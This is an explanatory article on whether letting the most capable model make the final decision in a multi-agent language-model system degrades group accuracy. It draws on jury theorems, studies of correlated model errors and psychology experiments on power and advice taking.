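# Does making the most capable AI model the final decider degrade a group's judgment?

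## What does it mean for one model to have the final say?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program trained on text that can answer questions, write code and carry out instructions. Developers increasingly use several models on one task, in what is called a multi-agent system. The models may split the work or all try the same question and compare answers, but the user usually wants a single result. Many systems produce it by letting one model make the final decision, usually the one with the best benchmark scores, which seems a sensible choice. However, a weaker model sometimes has information that the stronger one has missed, and if the stronger one dismisses it, the group gets a question wrong that one of its members had right. How much this matters depends on how often it happens and what the group is compared with.

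An agent is a language model that works on a task in steps, often using tools and exchanging messages with other models. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this cycle in Codex, the company's coding assistant. At each step, the model outputs either a final response to the user or a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The software runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model gives its final response. A report from another agent is added to the prompt in much the same way, as more text, and the model may build on it, misread it or ignore it.

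The final decider is the model whose answer becomes the group's answer, regardless of the others' answers. An adviser is any other member whose answer or reasoning the final decider receives before deciding.

### The seats of authority

An orchestrator divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. Anthropic's guide *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives automated code review as an example. One agent looks for security holes, another checks how much of the code the tests cover, others examine style and architecture, and the orchestrator merges their findings into one review. The orchestrator therefore chooses both which questions the agents work on and which findings to keep. It also relays information between agents. If the security agent finds a flaw in the login system that should change the architecture agent's conclusions, the architecture agent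 will learn of it only if the orchestrator notices the connection and passes it on. Anthropic warns that important details are often lost over several such handoffs.

An aggregator comes in later, reading several finished answers and writing or picking one. It normally sees the full answers, so if a correct one is lost at this stage, the fault lies in how the aggregator weighed it. A judge compares or scores answers, sometimes including its own. The judge is the final decider if the software returns the top-scoring answer, but only an adviser if another model reads the scores and then makes the decision.

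A model can also hold authority without writing any of the answer. In what Anthropic calls the generator-verifier arrangement, one agent writes a draft and a second accepts it or sends it back with criticism. This repeats until the verifier accepts a draft or the attempts run out. The verifier can block a good draft but cannot replace it with a better one. If the system returns the best attempt so far when the attempts run out, a drafter that ignores the criticism can still have its answer returned. According to Anthropic, a verifier with no criteria beyond "is this good?" will approve whatever it receives.

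### Deciding without a decider

The simplest alternative is a majority vote, in which each model answers separately and the most common answer wins. The strongest model's vote counts the same as the weakest model's, and no model has to read another's reasoning. Voting requires answers that can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Two ten-page reports never match, which is one practical reason groups tend to use an aggregator for long pieces of work.

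A weighted vote gives some members more votes than others, for instance based on their past accuracy. With weights of 3, 2 and 2, the two weaker members can outvote the strongest when they agree. With weights of 5, 2 and 2, they never can, so the strongest member is in effect the final decider. The difference between a weighted vote and a final decider is therefore partly a matter of degree. However, a weighted vote fixes each member's influence in advance, while a final decider reads the answers to each question before deciding how much influence each member gets.

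In discussion to consensus, members exchange answers and reasons over several rounds until they agree. No member has formal authority, but a persuasive or stubborn one may still have a lot of influence. The designer also needs a rule for when members fail to agree, such as taking a vote or letting a single model decide.

Terms for these arrangements vary. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study of 260 configurations, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) call a system centralized when it routes messages through an orchestrator and decentralized when agents exchange them as peers. Even a system with no coordinator can give one agent special authority. Anthropic describes a system in which all agents read from and write to a shared store of findings, and one way to end the work is to appoint an agent to decide when the findings are sufficient.

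### The strongest model on top

The makers of the leading models recommend having one model lead others. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano* describes a setup in Codex where a larger model keeps "planning, coordination, and final judgment" while smaller ones search the code, review large files and process documents in parallel. OpenAI's developer guide, *Subagents*, gives a reason that has little to do with judgment: test logs and exploration notes clutter a long conversation and make the main agent less reliable, so the helpers should return summaries instead of raw output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for its most capable generally available model, advertises the model as "our strongest lead agent", able to coordinate hundreds of subordinate agents or even more than a thousand.

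*Coordinator pattern* (Abrams, 2026), a tutorial on Anthropic's developer site, gives an example of a model with the final say. The coordinator, an earlier model called Fable 5, has no web access. Cheaper Sonnet 5 workers read the pages and send back findings, so the coordinator never sees the pages themselves. The test was to find the entrance fee and reservation rules for each of the ten largest national parks in the contiguous United States, twenty facts in all. Abrams also gave the question to Fable 5 working alone, with instructions to verify its answers just as carefully. The team was about 2.5 times cheaper and three times faster.

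Both runs also made the same mistake. They checked all twenty facts against the park service's website, but drew up the list of parks from memory and put Kings Canyon in tenth place, where Great Smoky Mountains belongs. Hierarchy did not cause the error, since the solo model made it too, but the team had workers who could have caught it, and the coordinator never asked them to check the list. Abrams raises a different danger for tasks that call for fine judgment of the documents themselves, which is that a cheap model may leave what mattered out of its summary. The weaker model's information is then lost before the final decider can reject it.

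Companies also sell other arrangements. Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* describes a mode of Researcher, a research assistant in Copilot, in which OpenAI's GPT writes a report and Claude then checks and improves it before delivery. In another mode, Model Council, both models write full reports, which are shown side by side with a summary of where they agree and differ. The user can then see what each model found and make the final decision. In Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026), a smaller model decides and a larger one advises, which reverses the usual order.

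### Worse than what?

To say that a final decider degrades a group's judgment is to compare the group with something, and there are at least four candidates.

The least demanding baseline is the average member, the mean accuracy of all the models working alone. A group led by its strongest model should beat this easily, because the leader could ignore the other models and still be above average. The best-member baseline is the accuracy of the strongest model working alone. If the group does no better than that, the other members have added nothing to its accuracy, although they may have saved money or time.

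Comparing a final decider's answers with a vote among the same members comes closest to isolating the effect of putting one model in charge, because only the rule for reaching an answer changes. A group with a final decider can beat its best member working alone and still do worse than it would have by voting.

The most demanding comparison is the at-least-one-correct ceiling, the share of questions that at least one member of the group answers correctly. To reach it, a decider would have to recognise the right answer every time a member gave it, which real deciders cannot do. On multiple-choice tests, the ceiling also overstates what the group knows, because it counts lucky guesses. If four models guessed at random on questions with four options, at least one would be correct about 68% of the time.

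The figures companies publish mostly concern the best-member baseline, and they fall both above and below it. According to The Decoder's article *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*, Fable 5 directing Sonnet 5 workers scored slightly below the baseline on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, reaching 96% of its solo performance at 46% of the cost. In an older Anthropic result quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Claude Opus 4 leading a team of Sonnet 4 agents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal research test.

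Neither figure is much evidence about judgment. The workers in these systems mainly do extra reading, each in its own context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once), so a gain may come from the extra material and a loss from poor summaries. There is also no count of the correct findings that the lead model received and rejected. Counting them would require knowing what the decider would have answered alone, what its advisers answered, and what it answered after reading their responses.

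### The accounting

Suppose that the decider first answers each question alone, then reads the advisers' answers, then gives the group's answer. Let *a* be the probability that it is right alone. Let *d* be the probability that it gives up its answer for a wrong one when it was right, and *r* the probability that it ends with a right answer when it was wrong. Its accuracy with advisers is

accuracy = *a*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

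where the first product covers the right answers it keeps and the second the wrong answers it repairs.

For a strong decider with *a* = 0.90, *d* = 0.02 and *r* = 0.30, the formula gives 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.912, or 91.2%. If at least one adviser is right on 60% of the questions the decider misses alone, the at-least-one-correct ceiling is 90% plus 60% of the remaining 10%, or 96%. Over 1,000 questions, the counts are as follows.

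| Decider alone | What happens after it reads the advice | Questions | Group's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Keeps its answer | 882 | Right |
| Right | Switches to an adviser's wrong answer | 18 | Wrong |
| Wrong | Adopts an adviser's right answer | 30 | Right |
| Wrong | Rejects an adviser's right answer | 30 | Wrong |
| Wrong | No adviser is right either | 40 | Wrong |

The 18 cases in the second row are harmful deference, where the decider gives up its own correct answer for an adviser's wrong one. The 30 in the fourth row are harmful override, where the decider rejects an adviser's correct answer and gives a wrong one. These 48 cases account for the entire gap between the group's 912 right answers and the ceiling of 960. The group beat its best member by 12 questions out of a possible 60, so the arrangement succeeds by the best-member baseline but misses four-fifths of the available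 improvement.

(The table assumes that every final answer came from some member. An aggregator that writes a fresh answer may hit on a right one that nobody gave, and so in principle pass the ceiling, or it may talk itself out of a right answer without any adviser having suggested the wrong one.)

Of the two errors, only giving up right answers can push a group below its best member, and it does so whenever *a* × *d* is larger than (1 − *a*) × *r*. Harmful override can at worst leave the group at *a*, which is what a decider that rejects all advice scores. For advice to raise the score, *r* must be more than nine times *d* if the decider is right 90% of the time, more than 99 times *d* at 99%, and only larger than *d* at 50%. There is therefore good reason for a very accurate model to be hard to persuade, and a low rate of taking advice is not in itself a sign of bad judgment.

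A decider can also lose only a limited amount of accuracy by ignoring all advice. Compared with the ceiling, it loses (1 − *a*) times the share of its misses on which some adviser was right. In the example, that is 0.10 × 0.60, or six percentage points. With the same 60% share, a decider that is right 98% of the time could lose 1.2 points, and one that is right 40% of the time could lose 36. These are upper limits, since no realistic way of deciding would pick out every correct answer.

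OpenAI's published scores illustrate how much a final decider could lose by ignoring a weaker model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-5.4 scored 93.0% and GPT-5.4 mini scored 88.0%. If mini were the only adviser, GPT-5.4 could lose at most seven points by ignoring it, because GPT-5.4 missed only 7% of the questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of expert questions, the two models scored 39.8% and 28.2% without tools. The most GPT-5.4 could lose there is 28.2 points, if it got wrong every question that mini got right. The actual loss could be close to zero on both tests if GPT-5.4 also got most of those questions right. A hard task leaves much to lose only if the weaker models correctly answer questions that the strongest model gets wrong, and separate scores don't show how often that happens.

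## When should the most accurate member of a group decide alone?

Weaker members can help a group only if the group has some way to tell when they are right and its strongest member is wrong. If members only vote, probability theory shows how much the group can learn from their votes and when it should follow its best member alone. This use of the theory goes back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, studied how likely juries are to reach correct verdicts.

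Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a group that chooses between two options by simple majority. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983) list its assumptions in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*. Exactly one option is correct, and before the vote each is equally likely to be the correct one. Every voter has the same probability of choosing correctly. The choices are also independent, so one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely. If the voters are right more than half the time, the group's accuracy rises toward 100% as it grows. If they are right less than half the time, its accuracy falls toward zero. A majority vote among thirteen voters who are each right 80% of the time is right more than 99% of the time.

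Grofman and colleagues report that the majority in a very large group is almost certain to be right if the voters' average accuracy exceeds one half, even if some voters are more skilled than others. But in a small group, a simple majority can do worse than the best member, because three weak voters can outvote two strong ones.

### Weighing votes by skill

Suppose that a member who is right 90% of the time votes yes. That vote is nine times as likely if the correct answer is yes (probability 0.9) as if it is no (probability 0.1), so it multiplies the odds in favour of yes by nine. In general, a vote from a member who is right with probability *p* multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by *p*/(1 − *p*). If errors are independent, these factors can simply be multiplied together. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and gives each member a weight:

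weight = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The group should choose the answer whose supporters have the larger total weight, because no other rule based on the votes alone is right more often. The usual references for this result are Nitzan and Paroush (1982), *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, although versions of it appeared earlier in work on making digital systems reliable.

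The most accurate member should decide alone if its weight exceeds the other members' weights combined. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* calls this the "elitist expert rule". A member's weight is zero at 50% accuracy, 0.85 at 70%, 2.20 at 90% and 4.60 at 99%. The weight depends only on the member's own accuracy, but the power it gives the member depends on who else is in the group.

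Shapley and Grofman give an example in which the best member of a group should stop deciding alone because another member improves. In a group of three with accuracies of 70%, 60% and 55%, the weights are 0.85, 0.41 and 0.20. The first member outweighs the other two combined and should decide alone, which gives 70% accuracy, compared with 67.3% for a simple majority. If the weakest member improves to 65%, the other two together outweigh the first, and simple majority becomes the best rule, with 71.9% accuracy. In a team of language models, upgrading an adviser can therefore be a reason to change who decides.

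### One strong member and four weaker ones

For example, a group of five might answer a yes-or-no question, with each member's errors independent of the others'. The expert is right 90% of the time, and each of the four advisers is right 70% of the time. Each vote is weighted by the log-odds that it is right. If three advisers disagree with the expert, their combined weight is 2.54, against 3.04 for the expert and the fourth adviser, so the expert's answer should stand. The group should overrule the expert only if all four advisers disagree, because their combined weight is then 3.39 against the expert's 2.20.

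The group is then right when the expert and at least one adviser are right, which has probability 0.9 × (1 − 0.3⁴) = 0.893. It is also right when the expert is wrong and all four advisers are right, which has probability 0.1 × 0.7⁴ = 0.024. The total is 91.7%, compared with 90% for the expert alone.

A simple majority scores 89.0%. It corrects 65% of the expert's mistakes, compared with 24% for the optimal rule, but it also discards 8.4% of the expert's right answers, compared with 0.8% for the optimal rule. With an expert this accurate, the right answers it discards outnumber the mistakes it corrects.

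At least one of the five members is right on 99.9% of questions, which sets a ceiling for any rule that chooses among their answers. This ceiling means little on yes-or-no questions, because whenever two members disagree, one of them has to be right. The best possible rule for counting these votes scores only 1.7 points above the expert, who is 9.9 points below the ceiling.

If the four advisers are each right only 60% of the time, their weights add up to 1.62, so the expert should decide alone. Letting them overrule the expert when all four disagree with it would lower the group's accuracy to 89.0%. With four advisers, the break-even adviser accuracy is about 63.4%.

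| Four advisers | Expert alone | Simple majority | Overrule the expert only if all four disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 70% of the time, independent errors | 90.0% | 89.0% | 91.7% |
| Right 60% of the time, independent errors | 90.0% | 78.6% | 89.0% |
| Right 70% of the time, always the same answer | 90.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

In the last row the advisers are effectively copies of one another. Their four votes contain no more information than one, so their combined weight is 0.85 and the expert should decide alone. Shapley and Grofman recommend treating such a bloc as a single voter. A group that mistakes the copies for independent advisers will follow them whenever they disagree with the expert, and will be only as accurate as one adviser.

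Suppose the advisers all copy a single answer on only some of the questions, chosen at random, and err independently on the rest. Once the copied share passes about 8%, the expert should decide alone. Four independent advisers are all wrong only 0.8% of the time, so even a little copying makes a unanimous mistake several times more common.

Advisers should have more influence when a question has more than two options. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Majority Voting* that with *K* options the best weight is ln((*K* − 1)*p*/(1 − *p*)), provided that members err independently and their wrong answers are spread evenly over the options. With four options, the expert's weight is 3.30 and that of a 60% adviser is 1.50. Three such advisers who agree on an answer should therefore overrule the expert, unless the fourth sides with the expert. On a yes-or-no question, the same four advisers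 should never overrule the expert. With more options, members who err independently will often pick different wrong ones, so their agreement on one answer is stronger evidence.

### When members make the same mistakes

Language models that get a question wrong often choose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 74.6% for the average model and 90.5% for the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro. A majority of 15 independent voters with the same average accuracy would be right about 98% of the time, even on yes-or-no questions.

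Manrique and colleagues found that at least one of fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the questions. They conclude that the group has the knowledge to answer them, but that no unsupervised way of combining the models can recover it. The 98.4% figure doesn't establish the first claim, because fifteen models guessing at random would include a right answer on 98.7% of the questions. The second claim is too broad because they tried only an equal vote, among models whose accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. Some of the vote's shortfall probably comes from giving the weakest models the same weight as the strongest.

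Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent evidence a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families classified 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For *k* models whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of effective votes is

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

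The average correlation between models was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, whereas independent voters with the same error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. The best single model scored 71.8%, and it beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points on two other sets of sentences.

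The correct answer in these tests was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, so some of the shared "errors" may be a shared reading of an ambiguous sentence. But ambiguity does not explain everything, because the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes on the items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. Choosing models from different companies did not solve the problem either. In each of the three most strongly correlated pairs, the two models came from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

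Shared mistakes reduce the reliability of unanimous votes the most. If errors are independent, only the margin of a vote matters. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that when 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time split 8 to 6, the majority is right 84.5% of the time, the same as if only two advisers had voted and both had agreed. With independent errors, a unanimous vote of nine should therefore be almost infallible. But in Kohli's panel, unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the roughly 0.02% that would be expected if errors were independent. A final decider that gives way because every adviser disagrees with it may therefore be accepting a mistake they all share.

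The problem extends well beyond these panels. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when chance would give a third. The correlation was stronger between more accurate models, even after allowing for shared developers and designs. A designer who picks the most accurate available models as advisers may therefore be picking those most likely to share the final decider's mistakes. (Shared mistakes also affect judging, since a judge tends to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself.)

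AI models' errors are also correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event counts as an error for everyone who did not expect it.

Adding more advisers cannot make up for strong correlation between their errors. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) treat a model's errors as the result of one difficulty factor shared by all models plus noise specific to that model. They derive a minimum error rate for the group, however many models join. For models that are right 70% of the time and have an underlying correlation of 0.4, the minimum is about 20%, so one expert with 90% accuracy would outperform any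 number of them. They also prove that choosing the most accurate models for a team is best if errors are independent. When errors are correlated, a less accurate model with different weaknesses can improve the team more than a more accurate one.

Having different weaknesses does not guarantee that two models will do better together than the stronger one alone. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (Ali, 2026) starts from an identity for two models. If one is right on 90% of questions and the other on 80%, the share that only the stronger model gets right is ten percentage points larger than the share that only the weaker model gets right. If their errors are independent, the weaker model could correct the stronger one's answer on 8% of questions and replace a right answer with a wrong one on 18%. The pair therefore gains only if the rate at which it accepts the weaker model's corrections is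 more than 2.25 times the rate at which it accepts its mistakes. If the overlap in their correct answers is halfway between independence and the maximum possible, the figures are 4% and 14%, and the required ratio rises to 3.5.

If two models each cast one vote, the stronger should always decide alone. Ali instead had both models answer every question many times and added up the shares of their answers, giving the weaker model less weight. A weaker model that answers consistently can then change the combined answer when the stronger model's answers are split. In tests on ten models, the plain correlation between two models' errors barely predicted the gain from combining them. A measure adjusted for their accuracies explained about two-thirds of the variation in that gain on one large set of science questions, so the value of a second model depends on both its accuracy and how its errors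 differ from the first model's.

If the members are copies of one model, the rule for combining their answers hardly matters. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran teams of up to 30 copies of small open models on three tests and applied five rules to the same answers. One rule was a plain vote, two weighted the votes by confidence, one dropped the least confident quarter, and one let the single most confident copy decide. Compared with the plain vote, the other rules changed accuracy by less than 1.3 points on average and by about 5 at most. Theory predicts this, because copies have the same skill and so none is a better choice to decide alone. The result provides little evidence about teams in which one model is stronger than the others.

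A good rule can help mixed teams more, but finding one is difficult. Kohli also tried weighting each model's vote by its accuracy, which improved the panel by only 0.2 points on the main test. The nine models had similar accuracies there, so the weights were nearly equal and could change few decisions. Accuracy is also hard to estimate. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) estimates it without an answer key, but shared mistakes can mislead the simpler methods of doing this. If a group judges its members by how often they agree with the majority, it will rate the four copies in the example above as perfect and the expert as the weakest member.

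### Influence without a formal decider

A group can have a final decider in effect without appointing one. Grofman and colleagues describe a large group whose members are each right 60% of the time when they think for themselves. Each member follows an opinion leader with probability 0.2, and the leader is also right 60% of the time. In this group, 68% of the votes are right when the leader is right, but only 48% when the leader is wrong, so the majority is right exactly when the leader is. The group is therefore right 60% of the time, whereas by Condorcet's theorem it would almost always be right if its members voted independently. At this level of skill, the leader determines the outcome whenever members follow the leader more than one time in six.

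Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied the same danger in networks. Each person starts with an independent, imprecise estimate of some quantity and repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average of the estimates of the people they listen to. In a well-connected network, everyone ends up with the same weighted average of the original estimates, and a person's influence is the weight their original estimate has in it. Golub and Jackson proved that a growing crowd arrives at the truth only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero. If one person keeps 30% of the influence, 30% of that person's original error stays in the result, however many others join.

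The theorem is about crowds that grow without limit, so it is not an argument against a strong final decider in a team of five. In a small group of unequal skill, the best member should have more influence than the rest. But if one member keeps a large, fixed share of influence as the group grows, the theorem implies that adding advisers will not remove that member's errors.

*Liquid Democracy* (Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia, 2021) examines whether people should be allowed to delegate their votes to someone more competent. In its model, voters can see only their neighbours in a network, and those who receive votes can pass them on. The group can become less accurate even if every vote goes to someone more competent. If 1,001 independent voters are each right 60% of the time, a simple majority is almost certain to be right, but if they all delegate to one person who is right 80% of the time,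 the group is right only 80% of the time. Kahng and colleagues proved that no delegation rule based only on voters' neighbours can guarantee that a large group never does noticeably worse than by voting directly and sometimes does clearly better. Under mild conditions, a rule can do both if it uses information about the whole network and limits how many votes one person can collect.

Concentrating power causes these losses by discarding independent judgments. A panel of nine models equivalent to two independent votes has far fewer such judgments to discard, so letting the best model decide alone does much less harm.

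### Advisers who give reasons

This analysis treats an adviser as a vote with a known average accuracy. Its assumptions begin to fail when agents also share explanations, sources or test results, as they usually do. In particular, a member no longer deserves the same weight on every question. For example, an adviser that is right 60% of the time should overrule an expert that is right 90% of the time if it points to a line in a contract that the expert misread. Even when the expert rule justifies ignoring an adviser's vote, the expert should still consider the adviser's evidence.

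By sharing reasons, a group can also reach an answer that nobody voted for. Suppose a bridge should close if it has three faults, and three inspectors each find a different one. Each votes to keep the bridge open. No way of counting those votes gives the right answer, but the inspectors would reach it by telling each other what they found.

Independence fails too, because members who read one another's arguments may change their minds. Whether this helps depends on whether true arguments persuade more than false ones. Some of the jury results that Grofman and colleagues review rest on the assumption that a correct minority is no more likely to win over the majority than a wrong minority of the same size. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's debates among ten copies of a small model, correct majorities were more persuasive than wrong ones. On difficult multiple-choice questions, agents with a wrong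 answer adopted a correct majority's answer 89% of the time, while agents with a right answer gave in to a wrong majority 60% of the time. On maths problems the figures were 79% and 24%.

Writing out reasons doesn't make models' judgments more independent either. When Kohli asked the nine models to reason step by step before voting, the correlation between their errors rose from 0.39 to 0.46 and the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%. The models could not see each other's reasoning, so they were making the same mistakes separately. A final decider reading their explanations could easily mistake the similarity for confirmation.

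## Do people with power take less advice and judge worse?

A final decider who reads advice has to choose how much weight to give it. Psychologists study how people make that choice with a simple experiment. A participant estimates some quantity alone, such as the tuition fee at a university, then sees another person's estimate, and then gives a final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance towards the advice that the participant moves:

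weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses $20,000, sees advice of $30,000 and settles on $23,000 has moved $3,000 of the $10,000 gap, which is a weight of 0.3.

If the two people are equally skilled and their errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, the best weight on the advice is 0.5. Averaging the two estimates then halves the mean squared error, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. A weight of 0.3 still reduces it by 42%, so discounting the advice slightly adds little error. Even an adviser whose typical error is twice as large as the participant's should get a weight of 0.2. But a yes-or-no answer cannot be adjusted partway toward the advice, so on those questions the best member of a group should sometimes ignore everyone else.

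People tend to give advice too little weight even when nobody has power over anyone. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting, and often cite Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000). *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards advisers whose descriptions suggested low-quality advice, 37% towards neutral ones and 48% towards those who seemed likely to give good advice. People respond to expertise, but probably not enough. If an adviser's typical error is half the participant's own, the participant would do best to move 80% of the way towards the advice.

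The average weight people give advice can also hide very different habits. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (Helmer, Ventura and colleagues) analysed over 100,000 observations from 49 such studies. Compromise was the most common response and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people rejected the advice outright more often than they compromised. Someone who ignores advice on 70% of questions and copies it on the other 30% has an average weight of 0.3, but gains no accuracy from an adviser of equal skill.

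Discounting advice loses more accuracy when there are several advisers. Yaniv et al. (2012) report that people give other opinions about the same total weight almost regardless of how many there are. If a decider gives a total weight of 0.3 to four equally skilled advisers with independent errors, the mean squared error falls by 49%, whereas averaging all five people's opinions equally would reduce it by 80%.

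### Power and confidence

*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) tested whether power makes people discount advice more. Its hypothesis was that power makes people more confident in their own judgment, and that this confidence makes them less interested in advice.

The first study was a survey of 208 people who were about to start business school. Participants rated their own confidence and their power at work, for example over pay and hiring. About four colleagues per participant rated how willing that person was to take advice. Each additional standard deviation of power went with 0.12 standard deviations less advice taking. This relationship was weak and depended on adjusting for gender, time spent working together and how good a leader the colleagues thought the person was. Without these adjustments, the correlation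 was −0.09 and not statistically significant.

The link was stronger among 63 students who estimated tuition fees at seven American universities. Those who felt they generally had more power in their relationships gave less weight to advice (standardised coefficient −0.32). The advice supposedly came from a fellow student but was always the right answer, rounded to the nearest hundred dollars. Participants' mood did not explain the result.

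Neither study could show that power caused the difference, so See and colleagues ran an experiment with 254 adults, who estimated the value of the coins in three jars. They then randomly assigned the participants to write about a time when they had power, a time when they lacked it, or their recent meals. The average weight of advice was 0.19 in the high-power group, 0.28 in the low-power group and 0.26 in the group that wrote about meals, so the difference came mainly from the high-power group taking less advice. The high-power group was also more confident in its first estimates (4.32 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.90 in the low-power group), but those estimates were no more accurate.

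If power works through confidence, its effect on advice taking should shrink once confidence is taken into account. In the survey, the study of 63 students and a final experiment, the effect of power was then no longer statistically significant. In the coin experiment, it only shrank from −0.16 to −0.14, so confidence explained only a small part of it. See and colleagues measured confidence but didn't change it directly, so something else could have both raised confidence and reduced advice taking.

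### The cost in accuracy

Ignoring correct advice makes people less accurate, so the experiments with correct advice could not show whether discounting advice does harm in ordinary conditions. For their final experiment, See and colleagues used real estimates from earlier students as the advice, some good and some bad. They gave the tuition task to 126 students, who wrote about either having or lacking power. The average weight of advice was 0.19 in the high-power group and 0.25 in the low-power group.

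The high-power group's final estimates missed the true fees by $10,015 on average, and the low-power group's by $8,748. See and colleagues describe the high-power group as significantly less accurate, but the p-value was 0.086, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A better test compared each participant's final error with the error they would have made by always averaging their own estimate with the advice. The high-power group's error was $1,542 larger than it would have been with averaging, and the low-power group's was $498 larger. The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.013).

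The high-power group's error was 14% larger, which is more than expected from the small difference in the weight the groups gave to advice. If both groups had started with the same errors and the advice had been perfect, weights of 0.19 and 0.25 would have made the high-power group's remaining error about 8% larger. If the advice had been only as accurate as the participants' own guesses, with errors independent of theirs, the difference would have been about 5%. Some of the gap therefore probably came from chance differences in the first estimates, or from which advice people rejected.

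Seeing advice also raised both groups' average confidence, from 3.47 to 3.88, even though they moved only about a fifth or a quarter of the way towards the advice. A decider's greater confidence after consulting others is therefore poor evidence that it relied much on their advice.

### Ignoring experts

*Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) reports that power also makes people ignore experts, which would make it more harmful. Participants did a similar writing task and estimated either people's weight from photographs or the value of coins in jars. The table shows how often they ignored the advice completely.

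| Task and adviser | High-power group | Low-power group |
|---|---|---|
| Body weight, randomly chosen adviser | 65.6% | 25.7% |
| Coins, adviser without practice | 67.7% | 23.3% |
| Coins, adviser with practice and feedback | 75.5% | 9.4% |
| Body weight, adviser of average accuracy | 53.3% | 31.0% |
| Body weight, adviser in the top 5% | 56.0% | 6.7% |

The low-power groups ignored good advisers much less often than ordinary ones, while the high-power groups showed no significant difference. In the first experiment, a control group that wrote about a trip to the supermarket ignored the advice 34.2% of the time.

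These effects are much larger than those See and colleagues found. In the coin experiment, with 132 participants, the average weight of advice was 0.14 in the high-power group and 0.63 in the low-power group. Power explained about 35% of the variation in advice taking that the experiment's other factors did not. The corresponding figure for the high- and low-power groups in See and colleagues' coin experiment was 5%.

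Tost and colleagues attribute the disregard for experts to competition. In the experiment with the top-5% adviser, high-power participants felt more competitive than low-power ones when their adviser was an expert, but not when the adviser was average. Those who felt more competitive were more confident and took less advice.

They then tested this explanation on 202 adults, all of whom wrote about having power. Some expected to compete with their adviser in a later task, and others expected to cooperate. Those expecting competition ignored an adviser in the top 5% on 38.7% of judgments, compared with 15.1% for those expecting cooperation. The experiment had no low-power group, so it doesn't show whether cooperation removed the whole effect of power.

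### Leaders who talk too much

A person with power can also miss information by stopping others from offering it. In *When Power Makes Others Speechless* (2013), the same three researchers studied teams whose members each held information that the others needed.

In the first experiment, twenty teams each took part in a simulated climb of Mount Everest. The day before, the leaders of half the teams had written about a past experience of power. According to their teammates, these leaders talked 33% of the time, compared with 19% for the other leaders. Their teams achieved 59% of their goals, while the other teams achieved 76%.

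The next experiment separated the feeling of power from the position of leader. Forty-eight teams of three tried to solve a murder mystery using 45 clues that everyone had and eight that only one member had. One member of each team wrote about either having power or shopping for groceries, and in half the teams this person also wore a "LEADER" tag.

| Position of the person who did the writing task | Wrote about power | Wrote about shopping |
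|---|---|---|
| Named as leader | 25.0% solved | 75.0% solved |
| Not named as leader | 61.5% solved | 54.5% solved |

Teams did badly when their leader both held the title and had written about power. They also learned fewer of the eight unshared clues, averaging 4.2 compared with 5.4 in teams whose leader had written about shopping. Teammates described people who had written about power as somewhat more domineering whether or not they had the title, but only those with the title talked more. Tost and colleagues conclude that teammates deferred to them because of the title.

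Being named leader did not have this effect on its own. Teams whose leader had written about shopping did best, but their lead over teams without a leader could easily be due to chance, since each condition had only about 12 teams. The experiment does not show that putting someone in charge harms a group.

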